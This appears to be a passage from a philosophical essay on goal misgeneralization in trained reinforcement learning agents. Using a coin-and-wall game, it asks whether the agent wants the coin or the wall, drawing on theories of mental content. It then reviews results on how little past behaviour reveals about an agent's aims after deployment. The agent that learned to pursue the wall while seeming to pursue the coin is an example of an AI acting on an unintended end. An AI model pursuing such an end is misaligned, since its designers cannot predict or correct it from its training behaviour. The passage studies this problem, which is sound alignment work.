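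A person who notices that two of her desires conflict can give one up by her own standards, perhaps without any new reward. A reward head has no procedure for this, so engineers would have to supply one. For example, they could train several heads on the same data from different random seeds and discount the ratings on which the heads disagree. This would probably remove many accidental high ratings, much as averaging five reward networks removed the failures that McKinney and colleagues saw. But if half the heads favored the coin and half the wall, it would also remove their ratings of the coin and the wall. If all of them favored the wall because it was easier to detect, its high rating would remain, whether or not we consider that a mistake.

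Comparing reward heads resembles the solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein. On that account, no fact about a person in isolation makes her mean addition by "plus", but other people are justified in saying that she does if she uses the word as they do. Simon Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, and that whatever seems right to the community would then be right. Agreement among reward heads has the same weakness. Barman and colleagues add that other people continually correct a speaker, while a benchmark only compares a model with a fixed record of past judgments. Dreamer 4's recordings are also fixed. MuZero gets new rewards while it trains, but only for the situations it reaches.

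### Accepting strange ends

The remaining option is to accept that the agent wants the static. People sometimes want odd things, and a trained network's ends may not make sense to us either. On this view, we count all conditions as normal, so we don't need to decide which outputs are errors.

Anyone who holds that the finished weights settle what the agent wants has to say exactly which outputs count. Engineers often round a finished network's weights to make it run faster. Rounding may hardly affect the ratings of ordinary scenes but change which meaningless input gets the highest rating. They would then have to say whether the agent's strongest desire changed or one version of the network represented it better. Guardo notes that his argument still applies to people willing to accept surprising conclusions about meaning, because they too have to explain why these dispositions count and not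 others.

Accepting strange ends also makes the notion of an end less useful for predicting behavior. If the agent can't bring about the highest-rated input, and its planning never generates it, we learn almost nothing from the claim that the agent wants it most. We learn more if the agent has a very powerful search, which might find that input and lead the agent to try to reach it. The reply is therefore more plausible for agents that search widely than for one like Dreamer 4, whose finished policy doesn't use its reward head.

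### A new world model under the same reward head

Even if we accept the dispositional view, the reward head's weights alone don't settle the agent's end, because the head rates latent states and the world model determines what those states stand for. Suppose one number in the latent state is high when the agent sees a coin, and the head gives that number a large weight. Engineers then retrain the world model, and the same number is now high when the agent sees a torch. The world model may predict as well as before, since its other parts have adjusted, but the unchanged head now gives torches the high rating.

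If $f$ is the reward head, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the old and new ways of turning an observation $x$ into a latent state, then the rating of $x$ changes from

$$f(e_0(x))\quad\text{to}\quad f(e_1(x))$$

The end has stayed the same if we define it over latent states, and changed if we define it over things like coins and torches. The second definition fits better with what we usually mean by wanting something, and it also predicts better, since a policy retrained with these parts would go to torches. (If retraining only corrects a prediction, such as whether a bridge will hold, the agent may change its plans but its ratings of situations stay the same.)

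De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies a deeper version of this problem, in which the new model no longer contains the things that the old goal was about. In his example, an agent knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what its environment consists of.

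One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same format when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the inputs only stand in for it. For example, a reward predictor that rated screen images directly would give a perfect picture of a diamond the same rating as a real diamond.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let $U$ be the old utility function, which gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. The agent looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and then rates a new state by the average utility of its old counterparts. To find $\phi$, along with a second map $\psi$ in the other direction, it minimizes

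$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

$T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are tables of the probabilities with which action $x$ leads from one state to another in the old and new models. $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state, and $D$ measures how far two such tables differ. The first term is small if the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting there and translating back. The last two terms require the models to agree about what the agent will sense. (The paper prints an extra map in each of these two terms, which would make the sizes of the tables incompatible.)

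De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc used a simple search to find the maps. Because the search could get stuck on poor solutions, he ran it ten times and kept the best result. That result matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

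The goal seems to survive here, partly because the agent can sense the right end of the corridor in both models. But suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same map gives the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The old goal never gave half credit. The 0.5 comes from how the map divides the middle place, so it is hard to say that the agent wanted this all along. One could also argue that the old goal was to be one step from the left end, or one third of the way along the corridor, and these are different positions once there are five places.

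De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for models with a small, finite number of states. He also raises the possibility of assigning utilities to only some states of a single model and having the agent generalize to the rest, which is very close to what a reward predictor has to do.

If engineers replace a Dreamer agent's world model and fit a new reward head to the recorded rewards, the new head may not preserve the old head's ratings. The recorded rewards fit both the coin and the wall, so even if the old head rated the coin highly, the new one might rate the wall highly instead. To preserve the old ratings, the engineers could run the old world model and head on many scenes, including some where the coin and wall are apart, and train the new head to give the same outputs.

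Copying the old outputs would also copy any mistakes in them. Suppose the old world model gave real coins and painted coins the same latent state, and the new one can tell them apart. Both de Blanc's translation and the copied ratings would give painted coins the full value of real ones. That preserves the agent's end if it wanted anything that looked like a coin, but preserves an error if it wanted real coins and the paint fooled it. The old weights would have been the same in either case.

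## What do theories of mental content say the end is?

If the same weights can belong to an agent that wants real coins and to one that wants anything that looks like a coin, then what an agent wants may depend on something besides its weights. Philosophers developed theories of mental content to explain what makes a person's or animal's thought or desire about one thing rather than another, but we can try applying them to a trained agent.

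The test case is the coin agent whose reward predictor rates the wall alone at 0.8 and the coin alone at 0.2. We assume that the agent plans with this predictor and that its other parts are consistent with the predictor. The game's program gives a reward of 1 for touching the coin, and in every training level the coin lies against the wall. In the first level where the two are apart, the agent runs to the wall. Engineers then train it further on such levels until it runs to coins wherever they are.

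### Interpretationism: what makes sense of the behavior

Interpretationism is the view that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behavior. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are two of its best-known defenders. Davidson held that an interpreter must be charitable, looking for beliefs that are mostly true and desires that fit together. Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. He thinks that anything whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

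An interpreter has to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together. An agent that runs to a wall may want to reach the wall, or it may want a coin and believe one is there. Both interpretations work equally well during training, because the coin is always at the wall. In the first level where the coin is somewhere else, it lies in full view on the left, and the agent goes right, toward the wall. The interpreter can still say that the agent wants the coin, but only by adding that it fails to recognize a coin away from a wall. The principle of charity counts against attributing this mistake to the agent, so the better interpretation is now that it wants to reach the wall.

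If engineers retrain the agent, an interpreter who considers its whole history has to decide whether retraining changed its desire or taught it to recognize the coins it had always wanted, and it isn't obvious which makes better sense. The best explanation of why the agent ran to the wall could therefore depend on what engineers do to it later.

Interpretationists can avoid some of this by counting what the agent would do in other situations as well as what it does. This agent would have run to a bare wall even before it met one, so the wall is the better interpretation of its end from the start. But interpretationists then share the dispositional view's problem of saying which dispositions are mistakes.

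### Does Lewis's naturalness favor the coin?

David Lewis also thought of content in terms of the best interpretation, but he saw that an interpretation can fit the behavior and still be wrong. One of his examples compares a desire for a long life with a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case the desire is for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. For someone born on a Tuesday, the two desires recommend exactly the same actions. Lewis proposed that, other things equal, the correct interpretation is the one that involves more natural properties. The most natural properties, in his sense, are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms.

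This would rule out many strange ends for the coin agent, such as reaching the coin in levels with fewer than 57 obstacles and avoiding it in the rest. It does little to settle whether the agent's end is the coin or the wall. Being a real coin is a rather unnatural property, because a definition of money has to mention what people do with it. But the coin in the game is only a round patch of pixels that triggers a reward, and the wall is a strip of pixels at the right-hand edge. Neither is clearly more natural, and being as far to the right as possible may be more natural than either.

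Lewis's naturalness also doesn't depend on the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents found yellow lines by using a single color channel because that was easy for the network, not because the green part of yellow is especially natural. If we replaced naturalness with how easily a particular network detects a property, we could probably predict the agent's behavior better. But that standard would describe the network's inductive bias, and Lewis wanted one that doesn't vary from one mind to another.

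### Teleosemantics: what training selected

Other philosophers think that an agent's history fixes what its states are about. In teleosemantic theories, the content of a mental state depends on functions, and a thing's function is usually what evolution or learning selected it for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Hearts pump blood and also make thumping sounds, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. A heart too damaged to pump still has this function. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking coins even if it sometimes responds to something else, so these theories can allow for mistakes.

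In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that training a network can create functions too, because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. He compares the network to a population of organisms and its features to their traits. Feedback from the environment plays the role of reproduction, since it determines which features last. If he is right, a part of a network has the function of producing whatever effect made training keep it.

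Fred Dretske's theory starts from a strict notion of indication. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if, under the local conditions,

$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

The connection between a state and what it indicates needn't be a law of nature. A ringing doorbell indicates that a person is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighborhood. If squirrels started ringing them too, the ringing would no longer indicate a person. A state represents $C$ if it has the function of indicating $C$, meaning that evolution or learning made it control some behavior because it indicated $C$.

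During the coin agent's training, the latent state that accompanies reaching the end of the level indicates a coin and a wall equally well, because each is present with probability 1 whenever the state occurs. The definition therefore doesn't determine whether training gave the state the function of indicating the coin, the wall or both.

Dretske found a related problem in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

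He proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with definite content. No fixed list of cues would then cover everything that can trigger the state, so it must represent the thing that the cues have in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. For a network, learning ends when the engineers freeze the weights. More learning also wouldn't settle whether the agent's state represents the coin or the wall. If the agent learned to find the end of the level by sound as well as by sight, both senses would still lead it to a coin and a wall together.

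Another objection, from Jerry Fodor, is that Dretske's theory needs a moment when learning ends and a state's content becomes fixed, and any such moment in an animal's life seems arbitrary. This is less of a problem for Dreamer 4, because its engineers decide when training stops. It remains a problem for MuZero as long as MuZero keeps learning from new games.

### Flies or small dark things?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including a lead pellet tossed past it. Philosophers disagree about whether the visual state that triggers the snap represents food or small dark moving things. Past frogs were in much the same position as the coin agent in training, because the small dark things that moved past them were usually food.

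*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses a similar case in dragonflies, which have neurons that fire only when a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. The dragonfly then chases the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. The neurons may represent prey, or just small targets moving in that direction.

Ruth Millikan considers the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. In the frog, the consumer is the system for catching prey. This system helped past frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that the frog's internal state represents frog food, however the frog detects it. On her theory, the state only had to coincide with food often enough for the frogs to benefit.

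Karen Neander ties content more closely to what the detecting system has the function of responding to. In the frog, that is something small, dark and moving. On her theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, although it gets no food. She and Peter Schulte argue that theories like Millikan's fit badly with the science of vision. Scientists generally explain how an animal represents invisible properties, such as being nutritious, by starting with how it represents visible ones, such as size and shape.

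For the coin agent, the coin corresponds to the frog's food. The game's program rewarded touching the coin and never checked for the wall, so going to the end of a level led to reward because a coin was there. By Millikan's reasoning, the agent wants the coin at every stage, and running to the wall when there is no coin there is a mistake, like a frog eating lead. Neander's approach suggests that the latent state behind the high rating mostly represents the wall, because it responds mostly to the wall. On that view, the agent wants the wall until retraining changes the state or its rating.

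Millikan's answer implies that two agents with exactly the same weights can have different ends. If one team's training program rewarded its agent for touching the coin and another team's rewarded its agent for touching the wall, the first agent's end would be coins and the second's would be walls. Teleosemanticists tend to accept results of this kind, since they usually hold that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their mental states refer to. On Millikan's view, an engineer could learn an agent's end only by looking up what its training program rewarded.

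### The kimu and the red flag

Paul Pietroski argued against Millikan's theory with an invented example. A mutation gives some of the kimu, a color-blind species, a brain state that occurs in response to red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climbers escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents space without snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

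Pietroski thinks this gets the kimu wrong. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Some kimu may never have seen a snorf and wouldn't recognize one at close range. Planting the flag separates red from safety, just as moving the coin separates the wall from the coin. In both cases, the creature goes to what it detects instead of what benefited it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. Carolyn Price, who holds a similar theory, defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red flowers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several possible replies. One is that wanting to watch a sunrise may be reason enough. Another is that if the kimu want to avoid snorf, the only rational explanation for their behavior around the flag is that they can't correctly represent snorf near anything red.

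Someone who holds that the coin agent wants the coin has to make the same sort of excuse, that the agent treats a bare wall as a coin. With this assumption, wanting the coin explains the agent's behavior as well as wanting the wall does, but an engineer predicting where the agent would go would be relying entirely on the assumption.

### Coin, picture or reward signal?

The wall is one of several alternatives to the coin as the agent's end. The coin produces a pattern of pixels, the pixels produce a latent state, the agent touches the coin, the program gives a reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights. The agent's end might be the coin, the picture of the coin, or the reward.

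Millikan argues that the frog's state represents food and not the image on its retina, because the image never fed a frog. Similarly, an image of a coin on the screen never triggered a reward unless the agent touched the coin. This argument may not be enough, because a frog can't catch food without an image of it, so past successes required the image too. Critics also point out that an infected fly or a nearby crow could have prevented the benefit, and ask why the state doesn't represent uninfected food with no crow around. We could also ask why the coin agent doesn't want a coin in a game whose reward code has no bugs.

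David Papineau's theory makes the reward a serious candidate for the agent's end. He starts from desires and holds that the object of a desire is the effect for which selection favored that desire. Touching the coin and receiving the reward were both such effects, but the training algorithm responded only to the reward.

Butlin's comparison between training and natural selection suggests a reason to identify the agent's end with a step before the reward. If reward plays the role in training that reproduction plays in evolution, an agent shaped by reward needn't want reward, just as a frog needn't want descendants. But the comparison doesn't determine which earlier step is the end.

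Theories based on history also have trouble with new desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection can't have favored the desire. The usual solution is that a new desire gets its content from older concepts, each with its own history. This could explain how an agent's rating of a coin on the ceiling gets its content, if the agent had encountered coins and ceilings separately. But the coin agent never encountered a coin away from a wall, so its concepts of coin and wall have the same history.

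### The reward theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder, and later Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder together, proposed a theory of desire that seems to fit agents with reward predictors very well. As Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the theory holds that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, and to be averse to something is to represent it as a punishment. Arpaly and Schroeder compare identifying desires with states of the brain's reward system to the discovery that water is H₂O. On their theory, some desires are stronger than others because they produce more powerful reward signals, which have a greater effect on the parts of the brain that control movement.

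For Schroeder, an agent represents something as a reward only if the representation helps produce the kind of signal that drives reinforcement learning. The original CoinRun agent may not meet this condition, since the game supplied its reward. Haas notes that animals have no such external source. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more observation, and the brain itself has to turn it into a reward. Dreamer 4 resembles an animal in this respect while it trains in imagination, because its own reward head produces its rewards. It is unclear whether the finished agent, which no longer uses the head, still has the desires or only the means to have them again.

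But the reward theory doesn't settle whether the agent desires the coin or the wall unless we add a theory of content. It identifies which states are desires, but what a desire is for depends on what the rated state represents. If the latent state that the predictor rates at 0.8 represents a wall, the agent desires the wall. If it represents a coin, as Millikan's reasoning implies, the agent desires the coin and is wrong about where coins are.

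Haas prefers a broader theory, on which desiring something means assigning it reward or expected value, whether or not the agent is aware of doing so. This covers means as well as ends. The CoinRun agent could then have desires after all, since its critic assigned a high value to being near the wall. But this would leave open whether being near the wall was an end for the agent or only a means.

### Which trained systems have goals?

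Butlin mainly asks which trained systems have goals at all. He begins with Dretske's theory of action, which requires that learning connect an internal state to a behavior because the state correlates with something in the environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training connected a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas to the output "panda", but AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything.

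AlexNet's outputs have no effect on which image it receives next. The actions of a reinforcement learner do affect its next situation, and it learns from where they lead. In Q-learning, for example, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $a'$ is the best action there. Jumping over a pit earns nothing immediately, but it gets credit if it leads to a state from which the agent can reach a coin. For Butlin, a system has goals if it produces outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value.

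A system's goals therefore depend on how it learned. A network trained to copy a reinforcement learner has no goals of its own, even if the two behave identically. A reinforcement learner keeps its goals after engineers freeze its weights, because its past learning still explains its actions. By this standard, Dreamer 4's policy probably has no goals while it only imitates human players, and acquires them gradually during training in imagination. In a later article (2024), he argues that agents that search forward through a model of their environment, as MuZero does, can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

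Butlin's account doesn't single out one end for the coin agent. He holds that a feature's function is the effect that made it persist. This principle favors the coin over the wall, because touching the coin brought the reward, but it doesn't favor the coin over the reward itself. Reward could be the better candidate, because he defines actions as outputs that learning selected for their contribution to total reward. He also doesn't offer his account as a description of having a goal in mind.

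### Rewards as a language for preferences

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and say that a reward function's meaning is a preference ordering over policies. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order, much as an active sentence and its passive version describe the same event.

Relative to the training levels, a reward for the coin and an equal reward for the wall are therefore two ways of describing the same goal, but they describe different goals once we include a level where the coin and the wall are apart. Whether the agent already preferred the wall during training then depends on which levels we count, and the analogy with language doesn't settle which ones we should.

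Some preferences can't be written as rewards of the usual kind, which depend only on the current situation. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each, and its turns don't affect where it goes next. We want it to turn the same way both times, and don't care which. The value $V$ of a plan is the sum of a part earned in the first room and a part earned in the second, so whatever the rewards are,

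$$V(\text{left, left})+V(\text{right, right})=V(\text{left, right})+V(\text{right, left})$$

The two good plans can't both be worth more than the two bad ones, because then the left side would be larger than the right. A reward predictor could express this preference if its latent state recorded the first turn. Abel and Ho report a theorem on limits of this kind. If ends are preferences over policies, an agent could have an end that its reward predictor cannot represent.

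In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain that a reward function can capture someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires the person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. They question whether people's preferences are always complete, for example when comparing a walk on the beach with breakfast. A reward predictor can't leave such a comparison open. It rated the wall at 0.8 and the coin at 0.2 before the agent had ever encountered them separately, so if its ratings are the agent's preferences, the agent was never undecided between them.

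### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett argues that there is sometimes no fact about what a state represents. He describes an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs cause the same state, and we call those cases mistakes because the owners want quarters. Then someone ships the machine to Panama. For years, US mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines accept both. In Panama the machine's job is to accept quarter-balboas, so the state now means that someone has inserted a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

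Dennett thinks that what the machine's state means when it accepts its first balboa depends on how the machine got to Panama. If a local drinks company chose it because it can detect balboas, the state means that it has correctly detected one. If it got there by accident, the state means nothing on that first acceptance. He doesn't think there is any deeper fact about what the state means.

Many philosophers would agree about a vending machine but not about people. Dennett sees no such difference, because natural selection designed people without leaving any record of what their parts are for. He holds that when more than one account of a function has good support, there is no fact about which is right, and that the same goes for what our thoughts mean. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, who have only ever met methane. If visitors show them acetylene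 and they call it glug, Dennett thinks nothing settles whether they have made a mistake, because neither their past nor their dispositions distinguish methane from flammable gases of that general kind. Once they learn some chemistry, they will have to mean one or the other, but that will be a change in what they think.

The coin agent in training resembles the tribe before its chemistry lesson, except that the agent's predictor already rates the coin and the wall differently. The tribe calls both gases glug, and the drinks machine reacts the same way to quarters and balboas. Dennett's argument applies better to things that an agent can't tell apart. Suppose the finished agent ends up in another game, where tokens that look exactly like coins have a different use. By his reasoning, it may be a token collector if engineers chose it for that job. If someone copied it there by mistake, there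 may be no fact about whether it wants tokens or mistakes them for coins.

### Does later behavior reveal an end that was already there?

A critic of indeterminacy can say that the first level with the coin and wall apart only reveals what the agent already wanted. The agent enters that level with the weights it had at the end of training, so nothing in the level gave it a preference for the wall. This is a good objection when the weights are frozen and the predictor gives one object a clearly higher value.

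The objection is weaker if the predictor rates the coin and the wall at 0.5 each and they are equally far away. The agent's choice might then depend on the order in which its search tries the moves, in which case it would reveal no earlier preference. The objection is also weaker if the agent keeps learning. Its later runs to the coin would be evidence of what it learned from the new rewards, just as the tribe's later use of "glug" would be evidence of its chemistry lesson. And anyone who accepts Millikan's theory can say that the run to the wall was a mistake and didn't reveal an end.

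Philosophers who believe in what Dennett calls original intentionality object on other grounds. They hold that human thoughts have definite meanings of their own, whereas an artifact's states get their meanings from the people who made or use it. On this view, the coin agent's end is the coin, but only in the sense that the drinks machine is meant to accept quarters. Dretske told Dennett that an artifact couldn't have original meaning when it was first made but could acquire it by learning. Trained agents learn, so for Dretske they might be an exception.

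The training program may also make an agent's functions more definite than an animal's. According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleosemantics is that functions aren't determinate enough to fix content. Dennett relies on the fact that there is no written record of what evolution selected for. The coin agent's engineers do have such a record, because a line in the game's program gives reward for touching the coin. But Dennett doesn't think a maker's intentions settle what something's function is either. Someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. Similarly, the coin agent's designers wanted an agent that finds coins but made one that is excellent at finding walls.

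According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, critics have often attacked Dennett for suggesting that intentionality depends on a stance we are free to adopt. This freedom is limited for the coin agent, because anyone who predicts its behavior by describing it as wanting the coin, without allowing for its mistake about walls, will be wrong in the first level where the coin and the wall are apart.

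The table compares the verdicts on this agent. If the engineers had frozen it instead of retraining it, the middle column would still apply.

| Theory | Coin and wall always together | First level with them apart | After retraining on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism, counting only actual behavior | Coin or wall, with no fact to decide | Wall | Coin, perhaps all along |
| Interpretationism, counting what the agent would do | Wall | Wall | Coin |
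| Dretske's indicator theory | Coin, wall or both | Still undecided | Coin |
| Millikan's and Papineau's theories | Coin, or the reward it brings | The same, with a mistake about the wall | The same, with the mistake corrected |
| Neander's approach | Mostly the wall | Mostly the wall | Coin |
| Reward theory of desire | Whatever the highly rated state represents | Whatever the highly rated state represents | Whatever the highly rated state represents |
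| Butlin | Coin or reward | Coin or reward | Coin or reward |
| Abel and Ho | One goal written in two ways, relative to these levels | Wall preferred to coin | Coin preferred to wall |

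## How can an observer find out which end an agent has?

Engineers have to decide whether to release an agent even if philosophers haven't agreed on whether there is a fact about its end. They need to know where the agent will go when the coin is not at the wall, and the easiest evidence to get is what it did in training.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer could learn from such evidence under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a model of what causes what in its environment and always takes the decision with the highest average utility according to that model. The observer can see the utility, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision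 in the training environment. The observer knows these probabilities but can't look at the model.

Bellot and colleagues define how predictable an agent is after a change in its environment that the agent knows about. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out a decision only if every model that fits the observations rates some other decision higher.

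### Two models, opposite treatments

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease. Each patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Healthy after treatment 0? | Healthy after treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
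| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI gives treatment 1. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment at that blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues give two models that both fit the table. In the first, treatment 1 would now cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 only 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. An AI with the first model would give treatment 1 and an AI with the second would give treatment 0, although the two had behaved identically until then.

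The observer can still put limits on how strongly the AI might prefer one treatment. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures none of the three unknown types and treatment 0 cures all of them, so the lower bound on treatment 1's lead is −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the lower bound on its lead is −0.8. Both bounds would be −1 without any observations, so watching the AI has tightened them, but the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's lower bound is above zero.

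Their first theorem generalizes this calculation. Suppose the change fixes some variable at the value $z$, and the AI has no other information about the case. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z]\;>\;P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y\mid z]+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

$P_d(z)$ is how often $z$ occurred in training after decision $d$, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z]$ is the average utility in those cases. Cases without $z$ all count as failures for $d$ on the left side and as successes for $d^*$ on the right. If the decision has no effect on how often $z$ occurs, the left side is at most $P(z)$ and the right side is at least $1-P(z)$. The observer then can't rule out anything unless $z$ occurred more than half the time, and in the medical example it occurred 40% of the time.

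This standard is very hard to meet. Suppose the coin lay away from the wall in 1% of training levels, and in those levels going to the coin always earned 1 and going to the wall always earned 0. The lower bound on the coin's lead would still be 0.01 − 0.99, or −0.98. The bound is this low because the theorem allows for hidden causes. For example, patients who naturally have a blood pressure of 1 may differ from patients who need a drug to reach it. A game that places its coins at random has no such hidden difference, and if the agent's model reflects this, the 1% of levels are a good guide to the rest. Bellot and colleagues show that such assumptions can tighten the bounds, as can observing the agent in more environments.

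Other complications loosen the bounds. If the AI's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds in the medical example fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, both fall to −1.

An observer can't answer some questions about an agent's aims from its behavior. For example, an observer might ask whether an AI means to be fair, in the sense that it expects a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behavior is compatible with an expected difference of zero, so the observer can never conclude that the AI means to be unfair. The range of possible differences also always has a width of 1, so the observer can't conclude that the AI is even close to fair.

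### When the end is unknown too

All these bounds assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize, but in the coin game the observer doesn't know this.

Bellot and colleagues briefly consider the case where the medical AI maximizes its own notion of health instead of the measured one. Suppose the observer knows only that when a patient is healthy by the official measure, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The bounds then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, both bounds are −1, and past behavior doesn't help predict the AI's next decision.

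Even if the AI counted every healthy patient as healthy, the first bound would be −0.6, not −0.4, because the AI might also count some sick patients as healthy. Similarly, a bare wall might count as a success under the coin agent's end.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes environment, goal and policy as a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal, as far as possible, from the environment and the policy. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows an agent's goals and policy can also recover how the environment works.

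One method gives the agent tasks that it can complete by achieving either of two outcomes. A competent agent pursues the outcome it is more likely to achieve, so its first move is evidence about the probabilities. If the agent does as well as the best possible policy on tasks of up to 101 steps, a theorem guarantees that the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most about 7 percentage points.

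Inferring any one of an agent's policy, beliefs and goal requires knowing the other two. Someone who watches the coin agent run to the wall knows only its policy, so they have to assume something about its beliefs to infer its goal, or something about its goal to infer its beliefs.

An observer can more easily find out which end an agent has if the agent has an explicit world model. Suppose an agent runs right even when the coin is on the left. Engineers can give its world model that level and check whether it predicts that running right leads to a coin. If it correctly predicts a bare wall, a false prediction about the coin's location can't explain why the agent runs there. The agent's reward predictor might still treat the wall as if it were a coin, and engineers couldn't tell that from the world model's predictions.

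### Agents and devices

An observer can also ask whether a system has any goal at all. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a formal test for this, developed earlier by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which compares two explanations of a path $\tau$, the record of what the system did. One is that it came from an agent pursuing some goal $R$. The other is that it came from a device $d$, a fixed rule that responds to what is in front of it. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the goals or all the devices:

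$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior, the probability that the observer gives each goal or device before seeing the path. A policy counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

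Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. They gave equal prior probability to every goal of the form "reach this square". Their devices could sense only whether the next square was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The researchers generated four kinds of path with simple rules, without training any networks for this test. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

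| Path | Score as agent ($-\log p_{\text{agt}}$) | Score as device ($-\log p_{\text{dev}}$) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it happens on a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

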